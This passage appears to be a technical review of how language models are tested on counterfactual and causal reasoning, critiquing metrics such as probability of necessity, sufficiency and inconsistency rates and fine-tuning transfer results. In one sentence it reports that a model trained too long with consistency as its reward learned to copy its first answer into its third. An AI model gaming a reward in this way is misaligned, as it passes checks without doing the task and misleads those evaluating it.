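The download scenario shows why differences between question types need careful interpretation. Phi-3 Mini got 47% of the factual questions about the effect of file size on total time wrong, but only 26% of the questions that supposed the file was twice as large. The second group may have been easier simply because most of its questions had the same answer. If file sizes are evenly spread over the stated range, the total time for a doubled file exceeds 120 minutes in about 79% of cases, so always answering "yes" would be wrong only 21% of the time.

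The strongest reason to keep fully stated questions is that abduction is useless without the other two steps. Someone who works out Ravi's fee but forgets to change the number of trays will still get the wrong total. A benchmark with both versions of each problem can show which part fails, as long as scores on the fully stated version are not treated as evidence about all three steps.

### Changing a question and changing it back

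Both versions require a known right answer. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a check that doesn't need one, called double counterfactual consistency. A model answers a question, then makes up a change to it and answers the changed question. Finally, it undoes the change and answers a third time. The model passes if its first and third answers match.

Lin and colleagues tested six small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families on existing sets of maths and code problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, most models were more accurate than consistent. On CruxEval, a set of questions about short Python functions, they were generally more consistent than accurate. Lin and colleagues take the GSM8K result as a sign that models had memorised solutions. But the task also requires a model to write a sensible change and reverse it correctly. In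 failed examples from Phi-4 and Qwen3 8B, the model reversed its change incorrectly, which could happen without memorisation.

Passing the check is also weaker evidence than it seems because, as Lin and colleagues point out, a model can be consistent and wrong. At the candy party where Dave has two candies, the right answers are "yes" at first, "no" if Anna is not happy, and "yes" once she is happy again. A model that ignored both changes would answer "yes" three times and pass, despite getting the second question wrong, which is the only one that involves a real change. This contradicts Lin and colleagues' argument that the third answer depends on the second being correct.

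A model that writes all three answers in one response can also copy its first answer into the third. Lin and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model for too long with consistency as the reward. Asking the questions separately would make copying harder, but would not catch a model that always answers "yes". The check also involves no abduction, because the model makes the change itself and has no hidden input to infer.

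Lin and colleagues used the check as a filter by having models try again until their first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. This improved results for most models on GSM8K problems with an added condition, but on altered CruxEval problems it helped the Llama models and hurt the others.

### Open-ended "what if" questions

Real counterfactual questions often have no complete set of rules and no single right answer. For *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 such questions from websites including xkcd's *What If?* and Worldbuilding Stack Exchange. To answer a question like "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?", a model has to supply the causal rules and the background facts.

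GPT-5.4 marks each answer in two ways. It breaks the answer into claims connected by causal links and judges whether the text supports each link, and it rates the answer against a list of requirements for that question. The final score is the average of the two. These scores correlated with human scores at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human markers.

GPT-5.5 did best of six leading models, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. The most common fault in weak answers from every model was a gap in the causal chain, such as a consequence with no explanation of how the change would lead to it. The marking assesses how well the models explain their answers, not whether their claims are true, so the scores are not percentages of correct answers and can't show whether a model inferred the right hidden facts.

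Wang, Du and colleagues also tested the same six models on CounterBench, a 2025 benchmark that states the causal rules and has fixed answers. The models scored between 77% and 86%. According to Lin and colleagues, the models in the original CounterBench study performed close to chance, so progress on fully stated questions has been fast. The six models also ranked differently on the two sets of questions, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro first on CounterBench and fourth on the open-ended questions.

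### Answers with and without written reasoning

The answer format can matter as much as the question. The training answers that Hüyük and colleagues use start with "Yes" or "No". A model that learns this format answers before it writes any reasoning, so an explanation that follows cannot change the answer. To answer correctly under the supposition about Anna, the model must compare the counts with the thresholds, override her mood and combine the results before it writes its first word. If it could first write "Bill has 7 candies, so he is happy", it could use that result in the next step.

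A wrong answer in this format is therefore weak evidence that the model could not solve the puzzle if it had room to write out its reasoning. Vashishtha and colleagues prompt models to reason step by step about their programs, so their test differs from the candy party test in the prompting as well as in whether the inputs are hidden.

Training for longer reasoning can greatly improve scores on one task and lower them on another. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B come from the same base model, but the DeepSeek model was trained on long worked solutions. On programs with while loops and a concealed value, it scored 63% on exact match, compared with 6% for the Instruct model. On the concealed word problems, it scored 61% and the Instruct model 73%. Following a loop requires tracking many intermediate results, while Ravi's bill takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

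Imposing a format can also make a model reason worse. Lin and colleagues found that giving Qwen3 models worked examples sharply lowered their accuracy on maths problems with irrelevant information added. The models did better with instructions alone, and in one case Qwen3 8B rechecked its work and corrected a mistake in reversing a change.

Answer length seems to matter less when a model can explain itself in both long and short answers. Wang, Du and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for longer and shorter answers to their open-ended questions, and its score stayed between 64.6 and 65.6. But even the short answers were explanations, so this result does not apply to a bare "yes" or "no" about Dave.

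## How answers are scored

The simplest way to score a model on causal puzzles is to count its wrong answers. Its factual error rate is the share of factual questions it gets wrong, and its counterfactual error rate is the share of questions containing a supposition that it gets wrong. Hüyük and colleagues report both rates and their average.

None of these numbers shows whether a model gets both questions about the same party wrong. Suppose two models each answer both questions about Anna and Dave at 100 parties, and each gets 20 factual and 20 counterfactual questions wrong, so every error rate is 20% for both models. The first model's errors are all about the same 20 parties, so it gets both answers right for the other 80. The second model's errors are spread over 40 parties, so it gets both answers right for only 60.

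A judgement about cause and effect needs both the factual and the counterfactual answer to be correct. At the party where Anna has 5 candies, Bill 7 and Dave 2, Anna's happiness was necessary for Dave's, because he is happy and would not have been happy if Anna had been unhappy. A model that answers that Dave is unhappy cannot reach this judgement, even if its counterfactual answer is correct. Hüyük and colleagues point out that a model could get exactly one of the two answers right every time, with error rates of 50%, and never judge necessity correctly. Guessing each answer at random would give the same error rates, but both answers would be right at a quarter of parties on average.

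### Necessity and sufficiency

Judea Pearl defined two quantities in 1999 that describe how a cause relates to its effect. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the effect would have been absent without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that the cause would have produced the effect, given that neither occurred. Writing x and y for "present" and x′ and y′ for "absent":

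```
PN = P(y′_x′ | x, y)
PS = P(y_x | x′, y′)
```

The subscript marks the intervention, so y′_x′ means that the effect would be absent under do(X = x′).

With Anna as the cause and Dave as the effect, PN and PS can both be calculated from the eight cases of the candy party. Anna and Dave are both happy at 10,692 of the 20,736 possible parties. At 6,804 of these, Dave would not have been happy if Anna had not been, so PN is 6,804/10,692 = 7/11, or about 64%. Both are unhappy at 3,888 parties, and at 2,268 of these, making Anna happy would make Dave happy too, so PS is 2,268/3,888 = 7/12, or about 58%. This is also the chance that Bill is happy, because when Dave is short of candies, Anna's happiness is enough for him only if Bill is also happy.

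### Divisibility by six

González and Nori used PN and PS to test language models in 2024. Their main example asks whether a whole number from 1 to 400 is divisible by 6, with divisibility by 3 as the cause. The counterfactual question asks the model to imagine that the number has, or does not have, 3 as a prime factor while keeping all its other prime factors. The numbers fall into four groups:

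| Number | How many | Divisible by 6? | With the factor 3 removed or added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 3, even | 66 | yes | no |
| Divisible by 3, odd | 67 | no | no |
| Not divisible by 3, even | 134 | no | yes |
| Not divisible by 3, odd | 133 | no | no |

Cause and effect are both present for the 66 numbers in the first row. None of them would be divisible by 6 without the factor 3, so PN = 1. Both are absent for the 267 numbers in the last two rows, and adding the factor 3 would make 134 of them divisible by 6, so PS = 134/267, or about 0.502.

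GPT-4's answers gave a PN of 0.984 and a PS of 0.505. If its factual answers were all correct, one wrong counterfactual answer of each kind would produce almost exactly these values. But PN and PS are proportions, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. A model that got the counterfactual question wrong for all 267 numbers would answer "no" for the 134 even numbers and "yes" for the 133 odd ones. Its PS would be 133/267, or 0.498, which is nearly as close to the true value as GPT-4's. González and Nori also report factual and counterfactual error rates, which would reveal these errors.

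The experiment covered GPT-2, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, all since superseded. GPT-3.5-turbo made almost no errors when asked directly whether numbers up to 50 were divisible by 6, but got more than a quarter of the counterfactual questions wrong. González and Nori collected ten answers to each question, then drew 500 bootstrap samples (new datasets sampled at random from the recorded answers) and calculated PN and PS for each. For every model, they counted how many of these estimates fell within a chosen distance of the true value. Only GPT-4's estimates overlapped with the true values, and only on the divisibility problem. The other problems in the main comparison were an earlier candy party problem and a question about whether the sum of three numbers is even.

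### Why a few errors can move PN so far

González and Nori took the correct counterfactual answers to the divisibility problem and flipped some at random. With a 5% chance of flipping each answer, the estimated probability of necessity (PN) fell from 1 to between 0.5 and 0.9. They conclude that a low counterfactual error rate can overstate how well a model reasons about necessity.

The size of the drop comes from how they calculate PN. They do not count individual cases, as in the table above, but use formulas that combine overall frequencies:

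```
PN = (P(y) − P(y | do(x′))) / P(x, y)
PS = (P(y | do(x)) − P(y)) / P(x′, y′)
```

Much of PN's sensitivity to wrong answers comes from the formula used to calculate it. A number without the factor 3 can't be divisible by 6, so P(y | do(x′)) should be 0. Flipping 5% of the answers raises it to about 0.05. The formula then divides this error by P(x, y), which is 66/400, or 0.165, so PN falls by about 0.3, to 0.7. With 20% of the answers flipped, PN falls to about −0.2, and González and Nori do report negative "probabilities" at that level. Counting how many of the 66 relevant numbers still have the right answer would instead give a PN of about 0.95 after 5% flipping, and could never give a negative value.

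The formulas also assume that the cause never prevents the effect, a condition called monotonicity. It holds for divisibility and for the candy party, where one guest's happiness never makes another unhappy. It fails for the sum of three numbers. Switching one number between odd and even always changes whether the sum is even, so PN and PS are both 1 by definition. But half of the sums are even whether that number is odd or even, so the formulas give 0 for both. A model that ignored the supposition would also get 0 for both.

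### Judging each party separately

Hüyük and colleagues keep the ideas of necessity and sufficiency but prevent errors from cancelling by checking each case. They sort cases into four groups:

| Group | Cause | Effect | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | present | present | Would the effect disappear without the cause? |
| Sufficiency | absent | absent | Would the effect appear with the cause? |
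| Absent necessity | present | absent | Would the effect appear without the cause? |
| Absent sufficiency | absent | present | Would the effect disappear with the cause? |

For necessity, every party gets one of three labels: necessary, not necessary, or not relevant because Anna or Dave is unhappy. The model's two answers imply a label, and the equations give the correct one. The necessity inconsistency rate is the share of all parties where the two labels differ. The other three groups have similar rates, and the average inconsistency rate is the mean of all four. Despite their name, these rates measure how often a model's answers differ from the correct ones, not from each other, so a model that is consistently wrong still does badly.

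Take a model that answers every factual question about Dave correctly but ignores suppositions about Anna, so that it repeats its factual answer each time. Its factual error rate is 0. Its counterfactual error rate is 7/16, or 44%, because reversing Anna's mood changes Dave's at that share of parties. These parties divide into two groups:

- At 21/64 of all parties, Anna and Dave are both happy and her happiness was necessary for his. The model implies that it was not, so its necessity inconsistency rate is 21/64, or 33%.
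- At 7/64 of all parties, both are unhappy and making Anna happy would be enough for Dave. The model implies that it would not be, so its sufficiency inconsistency rate is 7/64, or 11%.

The two "absent" rates are 0 because making Anna unhappy never cheers Dave up and making her happy never upsets him, so repeating the factual answer is always right in those groups. The average is (21/64 + 7/64 + 0 + 0)/4 = 7/64, so a model that ignores interventions appears to be wrong only about 11% of the time.

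### What the average rewards

The low figure comes from the way the four rates overlap. A party belongs to only one of the four groups, so a wrong counterfactual answer after a correct factual one can spoil only one of the four labels. The other three remain correct because they are "not relevant". A wrong factual answer spoils two labels, because it removes the party from its proper group and puts it in another. It does so whether or not the counterfactual answer is right. The average therefore simplifies to:

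```
average inconsistency rate =
  (2 × factual error rate + share of cases with only the counterfactual wrong) / 4
```

The highest possible value is 50%, for a model that gets every factual question wrong. A model with perfect factual answers cannot exceed 25%, even if all its counterfactual answers are wrong. The next table applies the rates to four ways of answering the counterfactual questions, assuming that the factual answers are all correct:

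| Counterfactual answer | Counterfactual error | Necessity inconsistency | Sufficiency inconsistency | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the supposition | 44% | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| Repeats the supposition | 27% | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| "Yes" if Dave has at least ten candies | 11% | 0% | 11% | 3% |
| Always wrong | 100% | 52% | 19% | 25% |

Hüyük and colleagues' own results show that the average inconsistency rate can mislead. In the power line scenario, supervised fine-tuning on factual questions alone cut Phi-3 Mini's factual error rate from 16.4% to 0.4%, but its counterfactual error rate rose from 27.1% to 31.7%. The average inconsistency rate still fell, from 14.5% to 8.1%. The sufficiency rate barely changed, from 27.5% to 26.4%, and better reflects what the training failed to fix.

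The average also hides a distinction that Hüyük and colleagues wanted to capture. They compare three imaginary models with the same average error rate. The first makes mistakes only on counterfactual questions, the second makes factual and counterfactual mistakes independently, and the third makes them in the same cases. The third does best on the necessity and sufficiency rates, which supports their argument for judging answers in pairs. But it ties with the first on the average of all four rates. If both have an average error rate of 20%, the first gets 40% of counterfactuals wrong and the third gets both questions wrong in 20% of cases. The four rates then average 10% for each model.

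A simple alternative is the share of parties where both answers are right. It would be 56% for the model that ignores suppositions and 0% for one that always gets the counterfactual wrong. Reporting it with the separate rates would show how often a model fails and where.

### More sufficient or more necessary?

When a model is trained and tested on Anna's effect on Dave, Hüyük and colleagues plot only the sufficiency inconsistency rate because, they say, "the cause is more sufficient than necessary" in this puzzle. Their equations and candy distribution give the opposite, with a probability of necessity of 7/11 and a probability of sufficiency of 7/12. The gap is wider across all parties, since Anna's happiness is necessary at 33% of them and sufficient at 11%.

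Whether PN or PS is higher depends on Bill's threshold, so a small change to the story would have made the remark true. If he needed five candies instead of six, PN and PS would both be 2/3, and with any lower threshold PS would be higher.

The sufficiency rate can reflect errors only at the quarter of parties where Anna starts out unhappy, so a model could get every question wrong at the rest and still have a sufficiency inconsistency rate of 0. The rate is also 11% both for a model that ignores suppositions and for one that looks only at Dave's candies when answering counterfactuals, although the first makes four times as many counterfactual errors. For this relation, the necessity rate would have distinguished the two models.

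### Effects along a path

All the scores so far treat each causal relation separately, but relations in the same graph constrain one another. In the candy party with a plain chain, where Anna affects Bill and Bill affects Cory, a model's answers about the two links should be consistent with its answer about Anna's effect on Cory. Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025) test for this consistency, which they call compositional causal reasoning, in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*.

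Their measure is the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), the chance that the effect would be present with the cause and absent without it. It combines the two earlier quantities:

```
PNS = P(x, y) × PN + P(x′, y′) × PS
```

For Anna and Dave this gives 33/64 × 7/11 + 12/64 × 7/12 = 7/16, which is the share of parties at which reversing her mood changes his.

In the plain chain, Anna's mood determines Bill's at half of all parties, and Bill's determines Cory's at two thirds. Anna can affect Cory only at parties where both happen. The first depends on Bill's candies and the second on Cory's, so the two are independent and their probabilities multiply to 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Calculating Anna's effect on Cory directly from the equations gives the same answer.

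The PNS of a whole chain is the product of the PNS of each link, as long as the cause never prevents the effect and every path between them passes through the variable in the middle. PN and PS do not generally combine so simply. Maasch and colleagues prove that the PN of a whole chain can depend on the PS of its first link as well as on the PN of each link. In the third candy party, the PNS rule fails because Anna also affects Cory directly. Multiplying the PNS of the two links gives 1/2 × 4/9 = 2/9, but the actual PNS is 2/3, because Anna's mood decides Cory's at 2/3 of parties.

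### Consistent but wrong

Maasch and colleagues check whether a model's answers are externally valid and internally consistent. Answers are externally valid if the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) they imply is close to the true value. They are internally consistent if the PNS for a whole path is close to the product of the PNS values for its parts. The researchers, not the model, calculate these values and products from the model's answers to yes/no questions about individual parties.

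A model can be consistent without being valid. Suppose a model answers questions about interventions by repeating the supposition, saying that every guest is happy if the supposed cause is happy and unhappy if not. In the plain chain, its answers imply a PNS of 1 for Anna and Bill, for Bill and Cory, and for Anna and Cory. These values are consistent because 1 × 1 = 1, but the true values are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/3 respectively. Checking consistency is useful when the true values are unknown, because it needs no answer key, but a model with the same bias in every answer can pass.

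A model can also be valid but inconsistent, because an estimate only has to be close to the truth to count as valid. If two estimates are slightly off in opposite directions, both may be close enough to the truth but too far from each other. Maasch and colleagues therefore distinguish four types of reasoner: valid and consistent, valid but inconsistent, consistent but invalid, and neither. They also use "valid but inconsistent" more loosely for a model that gets most parts of a path right but not the whole.

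Maasch and colleagues test models on a candy party with eight guests, arranged in a causal graph that starts with Xinyu and ends with Yasmin. Every path between the two passes through Celine and then Daphne. Each guest after Xinyu is happy if they get at least seven candies or if at least one guest directly before them in the graph is happy. Xinyu, Celine, Daphne and Yasmin form six pairs to compare, and Xinyu's effect on Yasmin can be built up from smaller steps in three ways. For each pair, the researchers generated 1,000 parties, asked a factual and a counterfactual question about each, and collected five answers to every question, which makes 10,000 answers per pair and 60,000 for the whole graph. They resampled the answers to get 1,000 estimates of each probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), and called a model valid if at least 90% of its estimates were within a tenth of the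 true value.

Of the seven models tested, only OpenAI's o1 was both valid and consistent. GPT-4o nearly fit the "valid but inconsistent" category when the prompt included two worked examples. It did well on most of the shorter steps and on their products, but none of its estimates for Xinyu's direct effect on Yasmin was valid. GPT-4o without the examples, Phi-3 Mini and the four Llama models were neither valid nor consistent. No model was consistent but invalid.

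### Why o1 was the exception

The written answers show where the other models went wrong. Llama 2 made a numerical error, writing that Celine "wants at least 7 candies but got only 10". Llama 3.1 wrote that Celine was unhappy because she had only six candies, without addressing whether Xinyu's happiness had made her happy. In a scenario about another party, GPT-4o wrote that Celine was happy and then that Daphne was not, although Celine's happiness is enough to make Daphne happy. Maasch and colleagues also found answers that missed some direct causes of a guest's happiness or stopped partway along the causal path.

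OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, which suits a task where the model must carry a result from one guest to the next. The prompts also asked for answers that were "as concise as possible", which may have discouraged the other models from writing out every step. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment cannot separate them from other differences in size and training. Maasch and colleagues take o1's success to show only that a capable model can solve the task and that their scoring works as intended. They recommend testing later models on harder graphs.

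They also report that errors increased with the length and complexity of the path for every model except o1. Part of this increase may occur because they measure error relative to the true PNS. Xinyu's happiness determines Yasmin's only if all seven other guests have too few candies of their own, while Celine's determines Daphne's whenever Daphne has too few. If each guest had too few candies at 60% of parties, the true PNS would be 2.8% for the long path and 60% for the short one. An estimate off by one percentage point would then have a relative error of 36% for the first and 1.7% for the second. Models may still lose track on long paths, as the written answers suggest, but reporting absolute errors too would make the size of the effect clearer.

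Maasch and colleagues offer a benchmark based on this method, CCR.GB, on their project page. It includes a fixed dataset and a program that generates new puzzles, with settings for graph size, the use of "and" or "or" rules, and the number of irrelevant details. The stories are about candy parties, flu vaccines, flower gardens or clinical notes. The flower garden and clinical notes puzzles do not require comparing numbers, so a model that scores much higher on them may have more trouble with arithmetic than with causal reasoning. The benchmark's questions cover each party with the cause present and with it absent, which gives both halves of PNS directly. Users can also score individual answers by ordinary accuracy, which takes far fewer questions than estimating PNS for a whole graph.

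### Turning a sentence into yes or no

Every score in this section is based on "yes" or "no" answers, but models usually answer in sentences. González and Nori give each question and answer to GPT-4 and ask it whether the answer is positive or negative. Maasch and colleagues have Llama 3 label answers as true or false, and Hüyük and colleagues also use a language model for this step.

A second model can handle more varied wording than a search for "yes" and "no", but it can also make mistakes. For example, "No change, Dave is still happy" means yes even though it starts with "no". González and Nori make such answers harder to score correctly by telling GPT-4 that words like "No" make an answer negative. Both sets of instructions also allow only two labels, so an inconclusive or contradictory answer still gets one of them.

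A misreading counts as a mistake by the model under test. If the second model read one "no" in twenty as "yes" in the divisibility problem, a perfect model's PN would fall from 1 to about 0.9 under González and Nori's formula, or to about 0.7 if the misreadings affected only the counterfactual answers. Checking a sample of the labels by hand would show how common such errors are. Asking for a fixed last line, such as "Answer: yes", would let a simple program read most of the answers.

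Misreadings can also distort comparisons of a model before and after training. A model trained on Hüyük and colleagues' "Yes" or "No" answers will probably give answers that are easier to read. If the second model misread some of the less direct answers given before training, the measured error rate would fall after training even if the trained model reasoned no better.

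## Training on one causal relation and testing on another

If training on Anna's effect on Dave teaches a model to reason about causes, its answers about other relations should improve too. Hüyük and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a small language model on some of the relations in a scenario and testing it on others. Besides the in-domain test, which uses the same relation as the training, they define five kinds of transfer:

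| Split | Trained on | Tested on | Factual question in training? | Supposition in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | A → D | A → D | yes | yes |
| Common cause | A → D | A → C | no | yes |
| Common effect | A → D | B → D | yes | no |
| Inductive | A → B, B → C | A → C | yes | yes |
| Deductive, cause-based | A → B, A → C | B → C | yes | no |
| Deductive, effect-based | A → C, B → C | A → B | no | yes |

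Here A → C means Anna's total effect on Cory, including any effect through Bill, so the graph doesn't need an arrow from Anna to Cory. The inductive and deductive tests use the two chains, and the other tests use the party with four guests.

The prompt contains the same story in training and in testing, with every rule stated. Only the question can be new, and often only the supposition or the outcome it asks about is new. In the inductive split, some training questions ask whether Cory is happy and others suppose that Anna is or is not happy, but none does both. In the effect-based split, no training example asks whether Bill is happy.

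### How the training examples are made

Hüyük and colleagues train Phi-3 mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. They draw 100 contexts for each training relation, collect ten answers to each question and repeat every experiment five times. They compare training on factual questions alone with training that also includes questions containing a supposition, which they call counterfactual feedback.

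For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a larger model, Llama 3 8B, writes out the right answers, and Phi-3 mini learns to imitate that text, which may be poorly written or unlike its own. For direct preference optimisation (DPO), Phi-3 mini generates the answers itself, and each right answer is paired with each wrong answer to the same question. Five right answers and five wrong ones make 25 pairs. If all ten answers are wrong, there are no pairs, so the model learns nothing through DPO from questions it always gets wrong.

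Causal consistency feedback also uses DPO, but it compares pairs of answers. The model answers the factual question and then, in the same dialogue, the counterfactual one. A program works out the four labels that the two answers imply (for necessity, sufficiency and their two "absent" versions) and counts how many are right. At the party where Anna has 5 candies, Bill 7, Cory 3 and Dave 2, the possible scores are:

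| Is Dave happy? | And if Anna were not? | Labels right |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 4 |
| yes | yes | 3 |
| no | no | 2 |
| no | yes | 2 |

The right answers are "yes" and "no", and the scores follow the same pattern at every party. Consistency feedback therefore gives no credit for a right counterfactual answer after a wrong factual one, whereas ordinary counterfactual feedback would reward that answer separately.

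### Results for the candy party

For the in-domain test on Anna and Dave, Hüyük and colleagues used 200 contexts instead of 100 for the models trained on one type of question, so that every model had the same number of training examples. Training on only factual or only counterfactual questions reduced errors on that type of question, but neither improved the sufficiency inconsistency rate, the measure they focus on for this relation.

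Training on both types improved the results. With SFT, the sufficiency rate and the factual error rate fell clearly, but the counterfactual error rate did not. The sufficiency rate can fall without it because a wrong factual answer also raises the sufficiency rate at any party where Anna is unhappy. With DPO, both error rates fell, especially the counterfactual one, and the sufficiency rate fell by less. Only consistency feedback substantially improved all three measures, but it had an advantage because its training score includes the sufficiency label.

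In the common-cause and common-effect tests, the necessity rate improved, more so with a common effect, but the sufficiency rate did not. Hüyük and colleagues attribute the improvement to recall, because the factual question is the same as in training and a correct factual answer is often enough to tell that necessity is not at issue.

Induction worked best. The paper's explanation is that the training examples involve both the cause and the effect in the test, though not together. Deduction also worked in the plain chain, but less well. In the chain where Anna also affects Cory directly, effect-based deduction worked to some extent. In cause-based deduction, no method improved on the untrained model on every measure, because the necessity rate got better but the sufficiency rate got worse.

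### Averages over one or two scenarios

Hüyük and colleagues summarise results on the applied scenarios (the breast cancer patient, the power line and the download) by dividing each model's average error rate by that of untrained Phi-3 mini. A figure of 0.50 means the error rate halved after training, and a figure above 1 means it rose. All three methods in the table use both factual and counterfactual questions.

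| Split | Scenarios tested | Training contexts | SFT | DPO | DPO with consistency feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | all three | 100 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Common cause | cancer, power line | 100 | 1.17 | 1.62 | 2.04 |
| Common effect | cancer, power line | 100 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Inductive | power line, download | 200 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Deductive, cause-based | cancer, download | 400, 200 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
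| Deductive, effect-based | download | 200 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

In-domain training roughly halves the errors, induction removes 31–42% of them, and common-cause training adds errors. But each transfer figure comes from only one or two scenarios. The highest error ratio, 2.04, is the average of two very different results. The error rate rose from 26.3% to 76.5% in the breast cancer scenario, a ratio of about 2.9, but only from 21.8% to 25.0% in the power line scenario, a ratio of 1.15.

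Ratios also give more weight to scenarios where the untrained model did well, because an error rate of 26% can almost quadruple before it reaches 100%, while one of 53% cannot double.

The in-domain average combines five relations, three of them from the download scenario. Results vary widely between relations, and no method is best in every scenario. SFT cut the error rate for breast cancer from 26.3% to 0.9%. For the effect of file size on the restart, SFT cut it only from 50.7% to 38.7%, while DPO reached 12.0%. SFT did better than DPO in the power line scenario, where it cut the error rate from 21.8% to 3.9% and DPO left it at 21.9%.

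Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, found a clearer difference between the methods. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on numerical questions about random causal graphs. After a short initial round of SFT, it scored 51.0% on an existing benchmark. Further SFT raised this to 70.2% and DPO only to 52.4%, while reinforcement learning did much better than either. The wrong answers used for DPO came from a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, so they may not have resembled the mistakes the trained model would make itself.

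The number of training contexts also differs between splits. Induction trains on two relations, so it has 200 contexts, twice as many as the common-cause and common-effect tests. Cause-based deduction in the breast cancer scenario has 400. Some of the apparent advantage of induction and deduction may come from having more training examples.

The deductive figures also appear to use the wrong baselines. Effect-based deduction tests the effect of file size on the restart, which untrained Phi-3 mini got wrong 50.7% of the time. The published figures match what you get by dividing by 53.1%, its error rate for the effect of the restart on total time. Dividing by 50.7% instead gives 0.94, 1.00 and 0.80, so SFT and DPO hardly helped. The cause-based figures appear to use 50.7% where they should use 53.1%, and correcting them gives 0.60, 0.57 and 0.55.

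### Most of the transfer is in the factual answers

The averages combine factual and counterfactual errors. Separating them gives a different picture, here for SFT on both kinds of question:

| Relation tested | Training | Factual question in training? | Factual error | Counterfactual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | none | – | 23.6% | 28.9% |
| | in-domain | yes | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| | common effect | yes | 1.5% | 20.4% |
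| | deductive, cause-based | yes | 1.3% | 22.4% |
| | common cause | no | 26.0% | 38.1% |
| Power line | none | – | 16.4% | 27.1% |
| | in-domain | yes | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| | common effect | yes | 1.0% | 26.4% |
| | inductive | yes | 1.4% | 20.3% |
| | common cause | no | 14.1% | 34.4% |
| Download, size → time | none | – | 47.4% | 26.3% |
| | in-domain | yes | 22.5% | 14.1% |
| | inductive | yes | 24.3% | 27.1% |
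| Download, restart → time | none | – | 47.4% | 58.8% |
| | in-domain | yes | 23.1% | 45.0% |
| | deductive, cause-based | yes | 25.4% | 53.6% |
| Download, size → restart | none | – | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| | in-domain | yes | 44.6% | 32.9% |
| | deductive, effect-based | no | 46.6% | 48.6% |

Wherever the training included the factual question, the factual error rate is within about two percentage points of the in-domain result, as expected, since the model is answering the same question about new patients or new files. Hüyük and colleagues name common-cause transfer and effect-based deduction as exceptions to the general improvement in the applied scenarios. These are the only splits in which the factual question is new.

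Counterfactual answers improved much less. In the breast cancer scenario, in-domain training almost eliminated counterfactual errors, but training on a different cause of the same treatment left an error rate of 20.4%. In the download scenario, inductive training slightly raised the counterfactual error rate. Always answering "yes" to those questions would give a lower error rate, about 21%.

In the breast cancer scenario, adding counterfactual examples to the factual ones did almost nothing to improve transfer. After SFT on factual questions alone, error rates on counterfactual questions were 20.9% in the common-effect test and 20.3% in the deductive test, compared with 20.4% and 22.4% after SFT on both kinds of question.

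The best evidence that counterfactual training can transfer comes from induction in the power line scenario. After SFT on both factual and counterfactual questions, the model got 20.3% of counterfactuals wrong, about a quarter fewer than the untrained model. After SFT on factual questions alone, it got 31.1% wrong. Training on both kinds of question used twice as many examples, because each context supplied two questions, but the factual-only model still got 32.6% wrong when given twice as many contexts. In the download scenario, the same control removes most of the gap, leaving error rates of 27.1% and 28.0%. The evidence for inductive transfer of counterfactual reasoning in the applied scenarios therefore comes mainly from the power line scenario.

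### Answering about the wrong treatment

An error rate of 76.5% on yes/no questions is too high to come from guessing or from always giving the same answer. Either would get about half the questions wrong, since about half of the simulated patients have surgery and a little under half have therapy. The model's answers must therefore depend on the patient's details, but in the wrong direction. Reversing every answer would have left only 23.5% wrong, slightly fewer than before training.

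The scenario's design may explain this. Its questions cover only two effects, surgery and therapy, so the common-cause test has to train on one treatment and ask about the other. Almost every patient gets exactly one of the two, so a model that answered the question it was trained on, whichever treatment the prompt mentioned, would be wrong for 39 patients in 40. With consistency feedback, Phi-3 mini got 80.2% of factual questions and 72.9% of counterfactual questions wrong, so it probably answered the question it was trained on for most patients.

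DPO on factual questions alone also raised the average error rate, to 66.3%, so counterfactual feedback was not the cause of the increase. SFT raised the error rate less, to 32.1% after training on both kinds of question and 29.0% after training on factual questions alone with twice as many contexts.

The same habit would cause far fewer errors at the candy party. A model that always answered about Dave when asked about Cory would get 26% of factual questions and 39% of counterfactual questions wrong, because the two have the same rule except for their own candies. The size of a common-cause failure therefore depends on how often the two effects have the same answer. If surgery and therapy had usually gone together, the same trained model would have appeared to transfer its skill.

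### Could the examples have taught Cory's rule?

Hüyük and colleagues give a causal explanation for why cause-based deduction fails in the chain with a direct effect, where Anna affects Cory both directly and through Bill. They argue that one cannot tell how much of Anna's effect passes through Bill without seeing an intervention on him.

The equations for this chain are:

```
A = (N_A ≥ 5)
B = A or (N_B ≥ 7)
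C = (A and B) or (N_C ≥ 9)
```

Training covers Anna's effect on Bill and on Cory, and the test asks about Bill's effect on Cory. Consider a rival rule that leaves Bill out:

```
C = A or (N_C ≥ 9)
```

This rule gives the right answer to every training question about Cory, because Bill is happy whenever Anna is, whether her own candies make her happy or she is assumed to be happy.

The two rules disagree only when Anna is happy and Bill is not, which requires an intervention on Bill. Suppose Anna has 8 candies, Bill 3 and Cory 2. All three are happy, because Anna's happiness makes Bill happy, and Cory is happy when both of them are. If Bill were not happy, Cory would not be either, but the rival rule still predicts that Cory is happy. The rules disagree in this way whenever Anna has at least five candies and Cory has fewer than nine. The probability of this is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the rival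 rule gets 44% of the counterfactual questions about Bill wrong, despite making no errors in training.

So far this supports the explanation. But a rule that leaves Bill out also fits every training question in the plain chain, where Cory is happy if Bill is happy or if he gets at least nine candies himself:

```
C = A or (N_B ≥ 7) or (N_C ≥ 9)
```

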